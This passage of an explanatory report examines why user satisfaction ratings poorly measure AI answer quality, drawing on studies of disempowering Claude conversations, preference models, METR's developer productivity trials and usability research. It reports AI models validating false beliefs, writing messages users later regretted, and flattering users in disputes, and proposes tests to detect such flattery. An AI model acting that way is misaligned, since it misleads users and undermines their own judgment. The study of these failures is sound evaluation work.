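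Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so people rating personal conversations more generously than coding doesn't fully explain it.

When there were signs that the harm had happened, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but users whose actions or judgments had gone against their values gave far fewer. Some of them had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

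The method partly explains this difference. The classifier identified harm from what users wrote, and someone who writes that they regret following the advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up, while someone who thanks Claude for revealing a conspiracy is likely to. But the difference also shows the main weakness of using satisfaction ratings to check for harm, because a person who has just adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false.

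The thumbs ratings are also limited because they came only from users who chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier flagged only the potential for harm, so many of the flagged users may have been well served, such as someone who wanted help wording a difficult message and was glad to have sent it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others.

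An automated score can have the same weakness if its developers base it on people's preferences. Companies train preference models to predict which answers people prefer, then use the models' scores as rewards when training LLMs. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial requests designed to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not greatly increase or reduce the share that were disempowering. A benchmark that used this model as its judge would therefore do little to reveal such answers.

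### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Users can also misjudge even how long their own work took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could use it, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

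The programmers expected AI to reduce their task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The measured times were also self-reported, since the programmers recorded how long they spent on each task. These records contradicted the overall impression they gave at the end. This may be because nobody did the same task twice, so they had to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Users have to make the same guess to answer a survey question about whether a model saved them time. Specific records are likely to be more accurate than a general impression.

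Becker and colleagues didn't measure satisfaction, and people can like a tool for reasons other than saving time. A programmer may reasonably prefer 119 minutes of easy work to 100 minutes of tiring work. That programmer could honestly rate the tool highly, but the rating wouldn't be evidence that the tool makes people faster.

#### METR's later results

The 19% slowdown does not describe current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

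METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. METR therefore considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

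People's own estimates have risen much faster. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks quick that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher may now spend a few minutes building an interactive chart that the project hardly needs.

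These estimates may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR reviewed the claims of seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. But the survey didn't measure actual output, so it can't show how far off the typical respondent was.

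### How closely satisfaction follows performance

Studies of software use found only a weak link between satisfaction and performance well before chat assistants. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) combined the raw data from 73 such studies. Satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.16 with effectiveness, such as making few errors, and 0.20 with efficiency, such as finishing quickly. Both correlations have margins of error of about 0.06, so the relationships are real but weak. Effectiveness accounted for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

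Sauro and Lewis disagreed in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009). In 90 usability tests, they found correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 among satisfaction, errors, time and other measures when people rated each task separately, and weaker correlations when they used one satisfaction rating for the whole test. A later handbook chapter, *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021), adds that the weak correlations came from published scientific studies and the strong ones from industrial tests, so the kind of study may also matter.

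The stronger correlations for single tasks are another reason to ask for a rating straight after each task. But even a correlation of 0.60 leaves almost two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Ratings of advice may follow its quality less closely than that, because advice about a family argument, for instance, doesn't have the clear signs of failure that software tests often have, such as an order that doesn't go through.

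### When satisfaction is the goal

Sometimes user satisfaction is itself the goal. Someone who asks for a joke wants to laugh. If they laugh, the joke worked, and their rating isn't wrong just because an expert thinks the joke is badly constructed. A user who rates a response higher because they like its tone or layout isn't making an error either, even if the facts are no better.

A harder case is enjoyment that comes from expectations. If people enjoy a story more because they think a famous model wrote it, their enjoyment is real, and a company that only wants happy readers might count it. But the higher ratings don't show that the famous model writes better stories, and the advantage could disappear if another model got the same publicity. A developer choosing between models needs to hide their names from raters, while one measuring how customers feel about the finished product should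 show them.

A user may also want encouragement. Someone who shares a poem written for a friend's birthday may hope for praise, but the same praise would be harmful if they were about to pay to print a book of poems. The developer has to know what the user plans to do with the answer, which is another reason to record intent along with the rating.

Satisfaction with leisure use can change too. A person may enjoy three hours with a chatbot at night and wish the next morning that they had gone to bed. If the user's own satisfaction is the goal, it isn't obvious that the first rating should count for more than the second. A developer who asks both times can at least see whether the ratings differ.

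### Checks for each kind of request

A developer can reduce these problems by hiding model names, asking for ratings again later, measuring outcomes and having experts review answers. Which checks are worth doing depends on the intent.

| Intent | What might raise the rating without a better answer | Most useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | A confident tone | Check the facts against a reliable source |
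| Professional problems | A feeling of progress | Test the result, record the time taken, and ask again after a week |
| Text work | The model's reputation | Hide the names, and ask someone like the intended reader to rate the text |
| Advice | Flattery | Have an expert review the answer, and ask again once the user has acted on it |
| Creative ideas | The model's reputation | Hide the names, and find out which ideas the user kept |
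| Leisure | The model's reputation, or the mood of the moment | Hide the names, and ask again the next day |

**Hiding model names.** Users may recognize a model from its style, so the developer should ask them at the end of the trial to guess which one they had. If most guess correctly, the trial wasn't really blind. When the name can't be hidden, as with a finished product, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring users' expectations and accounting for them. The developer could do this by comparing users with similar expectations.

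**Delayed ratings.** How long to wait before asking for a second rating depends on when a bad answer would cause trouble. For a recipe it may be that evening, and for advice about a job interview it may be weeks later. Many users won't respond the second time, which can distort the comparison. Suppose 200 people give a model's advice an average of 4.5 stars, and the 120 who respond two weeks later give it 3.8. If those 120 gave it 4.3 at first, their average fell by 0.5, and the other 0.2 of the overall drop comes from who responded.

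The developer should decide what counts as success before seeing any ratings. For code, success might mean that the program passes tests the model hasn't seen and is still in use a month later. Comparing two models avoids METR's biggest difficulty, because nobody has to work without AI and users have less reason to refuse to take part or to hold back tasks. The developer still has to account for people who do several things at once while an agent is working.

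Experts should review the answers without knowing which model wrote them or how users rated them. They should read highly rated answers as well as poorly rated ones, because a team that reviews only complaints will miss answers that pleased users but misled them. For subjective requests, experts should look for errors and possible harm rather than replace the user's taste with their own.

Developers can easily overrule a vague misgiving like the one OpenAI's testers had when the figures look good, so it helps to turn it into a test. To check for flattery, a developer could describe the same dispute to the model twice, once from each person's side, and ask each time who is in the wrong. If the model puts all the blame on the other person both times, at least one of its answers is wrong. A program can run this test on thousands of disputes before any user sees the model.
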